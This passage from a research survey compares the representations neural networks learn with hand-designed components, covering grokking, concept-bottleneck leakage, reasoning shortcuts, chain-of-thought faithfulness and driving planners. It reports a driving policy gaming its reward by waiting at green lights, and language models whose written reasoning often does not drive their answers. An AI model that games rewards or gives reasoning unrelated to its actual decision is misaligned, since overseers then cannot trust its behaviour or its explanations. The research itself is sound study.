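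The agents developed two strategies. Some travelled in straight lines and turned sharply when two neighbouring corners appeared at particular angles, reaching the patch after a few such turns. Others kept looping, which let them sample views in every direction while they drifted towards the patch. Random errors in the viewing angles disrupted the straight-line strategy but not the looping one. When the rays also provided distance, a third type of agent went almost directly to the patch.

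Govoni and Romanczuk designed their network without memory, so it could not have built a map as it moved. They found that the task can be solved without one, but only in a familiar place. The walls and the patch never moved, so training could build the layout into the weights, and the distinctive walls made it fairly easy to work out what to do from a single view. The blind agents had neither a fixed layout to learn nor distinctive walls to see.

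Rats searching for a hidden platform in a water tank follow paths similar to the artificial agent's, including loops that some researchers have dismissed as errors. The resemblance makes a map-free explanation worth testing in rats, but two different mechanisms can produce similar paths.

### Addition with waves

Sometimes a network has a clear internal representation that nobody expected. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 at 113, as hours do at 12. The network turned each number into a set of angles and added by rotation, whereas a designer might have expected it to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more.

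For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents the inputs a and b by their sines and cosines at this frequency, and combines them using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. It then scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c equals a + b modulo 113, because adding 113 rotates the angle by a whole number of full turns.

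A single frequency leaves some wrong answers almost as good as the right one. At k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Adding waves at other frequencies widens this gap, and the network used five in total (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 only about 1.4.

The evidence that the network used these waves is unusually strong. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed all the others. The network's error on new examples also fell when they replaced its output with the best-fitting sum of the five waves. The waves were therefore necessary and nearly sufficient, which they could not have established with a probe alone.

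### One neuron, two explanations

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin evolved recurrent networks to control agents that foraged in a walled grid (*Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, 1999). Poison was spread across the whole grid, but food appeared only in a zone in the south-west corner. Every agent could sense the cells immediately around it, and some could also sense their coordinates.

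In both groups, successful agents had a "command neuron". When it was active, the agent explored in straight lines, and when it was silent, the agent turned to examine nearby items and stayed in a small area. The researchers confirmed this by holding the neuron on or off, which controlled the agent's behaviour regardless of its location. In both groups the neuron was also mostly silent inside the food zone and active outside it, so a probe for location would have worked on agents from either group.

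The two neurons nevertheless used different information, as became clear when the researchers moved the food:

| Change to the grid | Agents that sensed their position | Agents that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Food zone moved | The neuron still fell silent in the old corner, and the agents ate almost nothing | The neuron fell silent in the new zone |
| Two food zones | The agents searched only the south-west corner | The agents fed in both zones |

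The neuron acted as a map of where food used to be when the agent had a position sensor, and as a short-term memory of eating when it didn't. Without the sensor, a meal silenced the neuron for about five steps on average, and the agent went back to exploring if it found no more food in that time.

The map depended on more than the position sensor. When the agent faced away from the zone, the neuron stayed silent at positions further outside it, which helped the agent turn back. The agents had no heading sensor, so information about heading presumably came from earlier positions or movements held in the network.

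These networks also illustrate the problem of two routes. In one agent without a position sensor, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues fixed each internal neuron in turn at its average activity, and only fixing the command neuron made a significant difference. Yet the other neurons together controlled the memory, because fluctuations in their combined activity determined when the command neuron switched back on. The poison contributed to those fluctuations, and removing all of it from the grid reduced the agents' performance by 10%.

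### What decides the outcome

Architecture limits what a network can represent. Govoni and Romanczuk's feedforward network had no memory of where it had been, so any solution had to work from the current view. Within those limits, architecture seems to have less influence than one might expect on which representation a network learns. The transformer-based agent in the simplified T-maze had a memory but did not learn to use it.

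Earlier researchers argued that transformers learn modular addition with one of two algorithms, "clock" or "pizza", depending on how their attention is designed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained circuits in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and concluded instead that both designs implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one abstract algorithm in both, despite differences between individual neurons. Even an image-generating diffusion model trained to add pictures of numbers uses periodic features and trigonometric identities, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026).

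The foraging agents provide the clearest evidence that a network's representation depends on which solutions are available to it. With the same task and type of network, adding a position sensor replaced a memory of eating with a map. The blind agents also support this, since Wijmans and colleagues found maps in their memories but no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of agents that could see. They suggest that vision allowed easier solutions. That is plausible, but it relies on a probe's failure to find a map, and the sighted agents may have stored one in a form that the probe could not read.

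Training conditions can change the solution a network learns even when the architecture and sensors stay the same. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in one house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest paths and succeeded in every trial in that house but in none elsewhere. Training in many houses made memorised paths useless.

The network that learned modular addition also began by memorising. It soon answered all its training examples correctly, but it failed on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data. Its training included a penalty on large weights, which gradually removed the memorised answers once the network could use the waves to compute them. Without such a penalty, the network in Nanda and colleagues' experiments never switched from memorising to using the waves.

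## What happens to interpretable components inside a trained network

Designers who want a network to use a particular representation sometimes add an interpretable component, such as a memory store or a layer of named concepts, and train the rest of the network around it. But the network may bypass the component because the same information is available elsewhere, or the component may come to encode something other than its intended meaning.

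### A robot policy with three memories

RMBench is a set of nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) grade each task by the fewest past observations a policy must keep to act optimally. Five tasks require only one, including Put Back Block, which is much like Pala and colleagues' task of returning a block to its original pad. The other four require at least two. In Battery Try, for example, the robot tries different orders and orientations until both batteries fit, so it has to remember what has already failed.

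The researchers also built a policy, Mem-0, with three memories. They chose what each memory would hold, whereas training determined what Zhang and colleagues' memory states contained. The anchor memory holds a summary of the camera image from the start of the current subtask. The sliding window holds summaries of the most recent images. The key memory holds a description and a final image of every completed subtask, which a planner uses to choose the next subtask. A classifier judges when a subtask has ended. Mem-0 does not divide the five simpler tasks into subtasks, so in those the anchor memory holds a summary of the image from the start of the task.

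The table shows success rates with each memory removed, and with the classifier replaced by perfect signals from the simulator:

| Version of Mem-0 | Five simpler tasks | Four harder tasks | Cover Blocks | Battery Try | Blocks Ranking Try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.8% | 28.5% | 68% | 28% | 18% |
| No anchor | 26.8% | 26.8% | 92% | 14% | 0% |
| No sliding window | 40.4% | 25.3% | 84% | 17% | 0% |
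| No key memory | – | 4.8% | 5% | 13% | 1% |
| Perfect end-of-subtask signals | – | 45.3% | 92% | 30% | 45% |

The last three columns are harder tasks. The fourth, Press Button, stayed at or near zero except with perfect signals, when it reached 14%.

In the simpler tasks, the anchor was the only lasting record of the starting scene, and removing it cut success at Put Back Block from 90% to 35%. In Cover Blocks, where the robot covers blocks from left to right and then uncovers them in order of colour, removing the anchor improved the policy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the anchor helps when nothing else stores the relevant history, but harms performance when it duplicates what the key memory holds.

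This explanation doesn't fit the other harder tasks. Without the anchor, success at Battery Try halved and success at Blocks Ranking Try fell to zero. The gain in Cover Blocks offset these losses, so the average barely changed. In the bottom row, the policy had perfect end-of-subtask signals and reached 92% on Cover Blocks with the anchor still in place, which suggests another explanation for that task. The classifier receives the anchor as part of its input, so the anchor may have lowered success by causing the policy to switch subtasks at the wrong moment.

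Chen and colleagues identify the classifier, not the memories, as the main bottleneck. Perfect signals raised Mem-0's success rate on the harder tasks by 16.8 points, more than its 9.2-point lead over MemoryVLA, the next best policy. More than half of the trials still failed, though, and Battery Try hardly improved. Across all nine tasks, Mem-0 succeeded in 42.0% of trials and MemoryVLA in 19.4%. Some of that gap may come from training, because Mem-0 learned from labelled subtasks and MemoryVLA did not.

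### How a concept's probability can carry the answer

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A person can read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong. A *hard* model passes on only a yes or no for each concept, while a *soft* model passes on the predicted probability, which usually makes it more accurate.

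A yes or no carries at most one bit, but a probability can carry much more in its decimal places. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts are useless. But the part of the network that predicts the concepts can see which animal it is, and can shade the probabilities accordingly. With invented numbers, and with 200 × (fur − tail) as the log-odds of "cat":

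| Picture | Fur | Tail | Log-odds of "cat" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.98 | 0.96 | +4 | Cat (98%) |
| Dog | 0.96 | 0.98 | −4 | Dog (98%) |
| Dog, after a person confirms the fur | 1.00 | 0.98 | +4 | Cat (98%) |

Anyone reading the concepts would correctly conclude that the animal almost certainly has fur and a tail. The rest of the network uses the difference of 0.02 to identify which animal it is. This use of the difference is called leakage. In the last row, a person supplies a correct fact, which makes the answer wrong.

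Joint training encourages this arrangement. If both probabilities were 0.98, the concept loss would be −2 ln 0.98 ≈ 0.04. Lowering one of them to 0.96 raises the concept loss to about 0.06 but reduces the answer loss from ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss for a 50/50 guess, to about 0.02.

Havasi and colleagues measured the effect on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. The weight in the table is how much the concept loss counted relative to the loss on the answer:

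| Model | All 112 concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The 0.1% figure is less striking than it looks, because a model that got each concept right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would also get all 112 right in only 0.1% of pictures. The corrections are stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with their true values, the hard models improved, but the jointly trained soft models got worse and still misnamed birds after every concept had been corrected.

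### Leakage without joint training

Leakage can occur even when the concept predictor is trained without the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the concept predictor first, froze it, and then trained a second network to decide from the predictor's two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The second network was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

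Nothing had encouraged the first network to encode whether a digit was odd or even. But its probability for "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a 4, so it contains some information about which digit it is. The second network learned to use this information.

Leakage can also replace a missing concept. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts but supplied labels for only two. The answer was "yes" if at least two of the three were true, so the third concept mattered only when the two labeled ones differed. Models were scored by how often they ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, with ties counting half. With the two true labels alone, ties occur only when the labeled concepts differ from each other in both cases. This happens in a quarter of pairs, so the best possible score is 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. The jointly trained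 soft model scored 0.999, so its two concept probabilities must have carried most of the information about the third.

A newer test measures how much leakage a design allows. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels among the training pictures, so that the labels were unrelated to the pictures, and retrained each model. On CIFAR-100, a hard model's accuracy fell to 1%, which is the rate expected from guessing among the dataset's 100 kinds of object. A "label-free" model, which learns its concept layer from an image–text matching system instead of human labels, still scored 65.3%, about the same as its 64.8% with unshuffled concepts. Its accuracy evidently didn't depend on what the concepts meant. However, the test shows only what the design permits, and a model with useful concepts may rely less on leakage.

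A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information the predicted concepts carried about the answer than the true concepts did. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and the leakiest of four designs scored 0.108. The ECBM design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

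### Remedies, and corrections that do harm

The simplest remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. This is only a partial fix, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about the data. It also tends to lower accuracy, partly because most models predict each concept separately. Havasi and colleagues recovered much of that accuracy by predicting the concepts in sequence, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account.

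Park's remedy also uses yes-or-no concepts, but sorts each picture into a hidden class with a typical combination of concepts. When a person corrects a concept, the model multiplies each class's weight by the probability of the corrected value in that class, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose earrings and a necklace each appear on 90% of dressed-up people and 10% of others, and the two classes are equally likely at first. The model gives a necklace a probability of 50%. Once someone confirms earrings, the probability of the dressed-up class rises to 90%, and that of a necklace rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. On the bird photographs, this model named 72.4% of species correctly, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary hard model under the same conditions. In the shuffling test on CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell to 1%.

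A model that predicts only from its concepts cannot make up for missing ones. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary in that case and can be benign. With only 22 bird concepts, a model designed to leak very little identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model with 500 additional unlabelled units. The second model's training penalized wrong answers given after all the concepts had been set to their true values, and correcting its concepts still improved its accuracy.

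Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used to identify a species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as for two copies of the low-leakage model trained from different starting points. This overlap is only limited evidence that the two models reason alike, because hundreds of small weights on unlabelled units can add up. The 26-point gain in accuracy suggests that they did, so a person who reads the 22 concepts sees only part of the basis for the answer.

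The penalty also applies only when every concept has been corrected, but a busy user will correct only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) gave similar models 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

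They suggest that a partial correction creates combinations the network has never encountered, because the named concepts change while the unlabelled units stay as they were. Their remedy adds a penalty during training whenever one more correction makes the answer worse:

penalty = max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it).

The new penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. An order counted as harmful if it increased average error at all, but the increases were small. The average worst increase was 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

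### Errors that fixed logic cannot detect

Leakage depends on a flexible receiving network that can learn to decode information hidden in the concepts. Neuro-symbolic systems replace that network with fixed logic. A neural network reads concepts from the input, and a human-written program computes the answer from them. The program can't learn to decode hidden information, but the neural network can still attach the wrong meanings to the concepts, because training usually supplies only the correct answers, not the correct concepts.

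XOR is the simplest case. The network sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the program returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| True digits | Correct answer | Digits as read | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The system has answered every question correctly even though the network has misread every digit. The training loss is zero, so more training or more examples of the same kind cannot correct the misreadings.

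Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such solutions reasoning shortcuts and give a formula for counting them. Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts the network reads, and β the program. A mapping α fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

One of these mappings is intended, and the others are shortcuts. For XOR with two digits, each of the four possible inputs has two readings that give the right answer, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings fit and 15 of them are shortcuts. This count assumes that the network reads both digits together. If it has to apply the same reader to each digit separately, only the correct mapping and the one that swaps 0 and 1 remain.

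The same formula shows how many mappings survive under other conditions:

| Training task | Digits read together | Same reader for each digit |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two digits | 16 | 2 |
| Same, and the concepts must allow the input to be reconstructed | 4 | 2 |
| XOR and AND of two digits | 4 | 1 |
| XOR of three digits | 65,536 | 1 |
| Any of these, with every concept labelled | 1 | 1 |

Shortcuts are ruled out only when exactly one way of reading the digits fits the training objective. Training the network to reconstruct its input still allows it to swap 0 and 1, because it can learn to redraw the correct digits from the reversed labels. Adding AND as a second task rules out the swap, because reading two 1s as two 0s gives the wrong answer. Using three digits, all read by the same network, would also expose the swap during training, because it would always reverse the answer.

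These cases involve the four factors that Marconato and colleagues identify: the logic, the training examples, the training objective and the network's architecture. A rule can exclude a shortcut only if the training examples include a case where the shortcut breaks the rule. If the training pairs for XOR and AND always contained one 0 and one 1, the correct answer for AND would always be 0, and the swap would again go unnoticed.

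The count assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. Under these assumptions, and for systems based on probabilistic logic, any other perfect solution is a mixture of the mappings counted. If the intended mapping is the only one counted, a network that fits the data perfectly must therefore have the right concepts.

These errors occur in practice. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) trained the well-known system DeepProbLog on XOR of three bits. The system learned shortcuts, even with an added reconstruction requirement. The table gives reason to expect this if the network reads the three bits together, because reconstruction would still leave 576 of the 65,536 mappings.

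One way to check a task for shortcuts is to swap two concepts at a time and see whether some training answer changes. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that a task must pass this check to rule out shortcuts, but that passing is not sufficient, because a longer cycle of concepts can leave every answer unchanged. For example, suppose a system sees two hands in a game of rock, paper, scissors and is told only who won. Swapping rock and paper would produce wrong results, but if the system reads rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock, it names the right winner every time.

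Ideally, a system that can't tell the possible readings apart would at least express that uncertainty. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) explains that many systems can't do this because they assign each concept an independent probability. If two digits, each 0 or 1, are known to differ, the readings 0, 1 and 1, 0 should each have a 50% probability. Giving each digit a 50% chance of being 1 doesn't achieve this, because it also leaves a 50% chance that the digits are equal. To give the correct answer with full confidence, the system has to assign all the probability to one reading, which may be wrong.

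Concepts that a network has learned incorrectly become dangerous when people reuse them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. It can learn to report pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. If engineers then allow it to pass red lights in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, it may drive at people. Labelling the concepts directly would prevent this, but the overview notes that effective prevention without costly labelling is an open problem.

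### Named modules and written reasoning

Neural module networks assemble a small network for each question from modules named for their functions. For "How many dogs are there?", one module might find the dogs and another count them. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) found that the modules' outputs differed from what their names implied. If training scores only the final number, a "find" module could mark every animal and a later module could pick out the dogs. The researchers added training signals for the intermediate outputs and chose module designs that restricted what each module could do. The modules then performed their named functions much more faithfully, with little loss of accuracy.

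Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like an interpretable component, but a model may not need it. Beger and colleagues could not tell from the written rules for coloured grids how a model had reached its answer.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning by replacing that reasoning with dots. The models usually gave the same answers without it. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of answers changed. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B, a small model, which changed 52% of its answers to questions about sports.

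The models may still have used the reasoning when it was present and drawn the same answer from another source when it was absent, as with the robot that had two copies of its cue. Answers changed more often when the researchers substituted incorrect reasoning. On a task about anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers, even though reasoning had contributed least to accuracy there.

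Some of that effect may come from the last line of the text alone. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that models can follow the answer stated there instead of the steps before it. To separate the two influences, it tests models on correct steps with a wrong final answer and on wrong steps with a correct one.

*Why2Speak* (2026) provides evidence that written reasoning influences the decisions of models that choose whether to intervene or hold back. It compared decisions made with the full reasoning, with the reasoning cut off halfway, and with the missing half replaced by neutral text of the same length. The neutral text controlled for the possibility that a model was reacting to the interruption itself. With this control, the content of the reasoning still had a measurable but modest influence on the decisions.

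## Engineered and learned solutions compared

Trained networks can succeed without the representation a designer expected, and they can bypass or relabel a component that a designer supplies. People draw at least three conclusions from this about how to build a system. Each needs further premises:

| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Don't build the representation | The network's substitute will keep working wherever people use the system, and the representation has no other benefit |
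| Build readable solutions by hand | Hand-built solutions hold up better in new conditions and perform well enough |
| Control which information a network can use, and leave the rest to training | Designers can close the unwanted routes without removing anything the task needs |

### Brooks and Sutton on built-in knowledge

Two well-known essays seem to support not building representations. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed dividing a robot's control system into parallel parts that each connect perception directly to action, rather than into stages that pass representations to one another. Mobile robots built this way worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

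People designed those parts, so the paper argues against one way of engineering robots, not engineering in general. A historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks as saying that critics often took the paper to advocate no representation at all. In the passages it quotes, Brooks describes a narrower target, an objective world model that keeps an entry for each object and tracks it over time.

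*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from the history of AI that building researchers' knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then stalls and a method that uses more computation for search or learning overtakes it. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The argument depends on computation becoming steadily cheaper and concerns which methods perform best in the long run, so an engineer with a fixed computing budget could accept it and still build a map into an agent. It does not address whether people can inspect or test the resulting system.

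Sutton and Brooks also disagree with each other. A week after Sutton's essay, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning moves human design work elsewhere instead of removing it. For example, people choose the network's architecture and label its training data. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed them around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture.

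Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, ran what amounts to a small test of Sutton's pattern. They trained driving policies by trial and error in a simulator, using two different rewards. One, from an earlier system called Roach, used hand-written rules about the right speed, position and heading. The other paid only for progress along the route:

reward = share of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − final penalty.

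The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and fall when the car breaks a rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the drive. The table gives average driving scores for two batch sizes, meaning the number of examples behind each training update:

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| With hand-written driving rules | 34 | 2 |
| Route progress only | 21 | 38 |

The built-in rules helped with small batches but hurt with large ones, which matter because they let training spread across many processors. The rules also led some policies to learn a shortcut, waiting at green lights, because cars received a reward for standing still at red lights and never had to wait long for the next one.

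With 300 million training samples, the simpler reward produced a score of 64. A rule-based planner scored higher, at 73, but it received the type and details of each upcoming hazard, which no existing perception system could supply.

### Finding objects in real homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) tested three systems on a wheeled robot in six unfamiliar homes. The robot had to find an object such as a couch or a toilet and stop within a metre of it in at most 200 steps. Each system made 60 attempts.

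In the modular system, one network labelled objects in the camera images and a program placed them on an overhead map. A second network chose where to explore, and a path planner steered the robot there. The classical system was the same except that it always explored the nearest unseen area. The end-to-end system used a recurrent network to turn images into movements, without an explicit map.

| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
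|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10 attempts, in one home |
| End-to-end, version used in all six homes | 48% | 23% |

Gervet and colleagues say the end-to-end result fell from 77% to 23%, but those figures come from different versions. The version they used in all six homes fell from 48% to 23%, which is still a large drop.

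In simulation, the best end-to-end version nearly matched the modular system, so those scores alone gave little reason to include a map. Outside simulation, the systems with a map did far better. Gervet and colleagues attribute this to the difference between simulated and real images. An object-labelling network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure when tested on simulated images, but only 0.10 on real ones. An overhead map of labelled objects looks much the same in both settings, and the modular system could label objects with a network trained on real photographs.

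The result gives less support to building everything by hand, because the modular system contained two trained networks. Its learned exploration method succeeded in 54 attempts and the hand-written one in 48, but this difference could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much the map itself mattered. Gervet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an end-to-end network that received labelled images instead of raw ones. Such a network might have transferred well without a map. The gap also reflects the simulators of 2022, and more realistic simulated images could narrow it.

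### Rule-based planners in simulated traffic

The nuPlan benchmark tests driving planners in 15-second simulations based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rule-based planner for the benchmark called PDM-Closed. At each step, the planner generates 15 candidate paths along its lane by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It assumes that other road users will keep their current speed and direction, simulates each candidate for four seconds, and chooses the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort.

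| Planner | Closed loop, reactive traffic | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| A basic car-following rule | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN, the best learned planner in closed loop | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open, a small learned planner | 54 | 50 | 86 |

PDM-Open received only the route and the car's own motion. Like AD-MLP on nuScenes, it did very well in open-loop evaluation without any information about other vehicles. In closed loop, however, PDM-Open could drift off the road.

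Dauner and colleagues won the 2023 nuPlan competition with a planner that combined rules and learning. The learned component adjusted only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's steering controller ignores, so it raised the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. When they let it adjust the whole path, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

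"Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning" concludes that rule-based planners remain promising, but it does not argue that designers should abandon learning. It acknowledges that its rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, cannot change lanes, needs a detailed map and error-free perception, and uses a scoring rule that closely resembles the benchmark's own.

The simulated traffic may also have helped PDM-Closed. In the reactive test, the other cars use the same car-following rule that PDM-Closed builds on. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, acknowledges that this may give a planner based on the rule an unfair advantage.

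Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced those cars with a model that had learned from recorded traffic:

| Driver | Random situations, rule-based traffic | Random situations, learned traffic | Hard situations, rule-based traffic | Hard situations, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
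| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The ranking reversed in hard situations, while PDM-Closed kept a small lead in random ones. According to Look, the hard set consists of situations that are difficult for PDM-Closed, but that cannot explain the reversal because the situations were the same with both kinds of traffic.

The learned traffic might favour learned planners, since both imitate recorded driving. But the replayed human drives also scored much better in it, which suggests that the rule-based cars had obstructed normal driving. PDM-Closed had partly relied on a regularity in its test, as a trained network can.

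Training by trial and error has also narrowed the original gap. On the benchmark where PDM-Closed had beaten the best learned planner by about 20 points, Jaeger and colleagues report 90.6 for their learned planner in reactive traffic and 92.1 for PDM-Closed. Their planner also took 14 milliseconds per decision, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed. The 2023 gap therefore seems to have been due mostly to training planners to imitate recordings, and much less to learning in general.

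### What hand design offers and what it costs

People can work out what a hand-written rule will do before they run it. The car-following rule sets a car's acceleration to

a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²),

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the safety margin. The exponent δ controls how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. With δ = 4, a car at half its target speed accelerates at 0.94a on an empty road and at 0.69a when the gap is twice the margin. When the gap equals the margin, it brakes slightly. The equation contains no term for moving sideways, so a planner that uses only this rule cannot swerve round an obstacle.

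Stated assumptions are also easier to fix. *RAD-LAD* (2026) traces some of PDM-Closed's failures in rare situations to the fixed set of lanes it plans along. It proposes a rule-based planner that can replan its route, which performed significantly better than PDM-Closed and recent planners that combine rules and learning. By contrast, Jung and Park had to swap joint values in a humanoid's starting pose to find out why it reached with the wrong hand.

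Separate parts let engineers locate a fault. Look froze the rest of UniAD, a camera-based driving model, and replaced its learned planner with 16 textbook planners in turn. Each planner received UniAD's detections and forecasts but no detailed map. Look tested them in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives.

UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher, with a best score of 41.8, and seven scored lower. Look had tuned the textbook planners' settings on other data, so tuning on the test does not explain the higher scores. The best textbook planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner.

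UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look could attribute those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car. Look did not repeat the test with the true positions of the other cars, so these 131 crashes could be due to perception, planning or both.

The same division into parts also passes errors from one part to the next. When another car steered towards the robot car, UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn, and the best textbook planner did no better than the learned one. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because UniAD's predicted road area often omitted the road the car needed to take. Similarly, five of the six failures of Gervet and colleagues' modular system in real homes came from the depth sensor, for instance when noise closed off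 a doorway on the map.

These comparisons cover only one driving model, whose planner is no longer among the strongest. On the same scenarios, a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9, higher than any of the textbook planners.

### Restricting the network instead of replacing it

One reader replied to Brooks's 2019 post that the trick is to encode knowledge that "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions". This resembles the idea that designers should control which routes to a solution are available and let the network learn the content. Gervet and colleagues similarly recommend removing details that are hard to simulate from a network's inputs, while keeping everything the task requires.

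A designer can also restrict a network's outputs. *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors* (Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen, 2012) describes a double T-maze in which two light flashes, each on the left or right, indicate the correct turns. The researchers evolved recurrent networks of the same size for two kinds of controller. In the first, the network drove the wheels directly, while in the second it chose between three hand-written programs: follow the nearest wall, turn 90 degrees left, or turn 90 degrees right.

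| Average success | Network chooses a program | Network drives the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 evolved controllers, in simulation | 87% | 42% |
| Best five, in simulation | 98% | 79% |
| Best five, on a real robot | 95% | 81% |

Evolution found good controllers more often with the hand-written programs than when controllers drove the robot directly. The remaining failures were mostly wrong turns by controllers that could not use the flashes correctly, which was the part left to evolution. Duarte and colleagues count reliable transfer to a real robot as a benefit of the programs, but this benefit is less clear. The directly driven robots did as well on average in reality as in simulation, so the averages show no transfer advantage.

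The restriction sometimes made the robot slower. The hand-written turns made it stop and rotate on the spot, whereas the directly driven robots could cut corners.

Carvalho and Nolfi's robots solved a similar maze largely by using their position in the corridor to remember. The program in Duarte and colleagues' controllers keeps the robot beside the nearest wall, which may have unintentionally limited this strategy and forced the network to store more of the information internally. Duarte and colleagues did not test where their controllers stored it.

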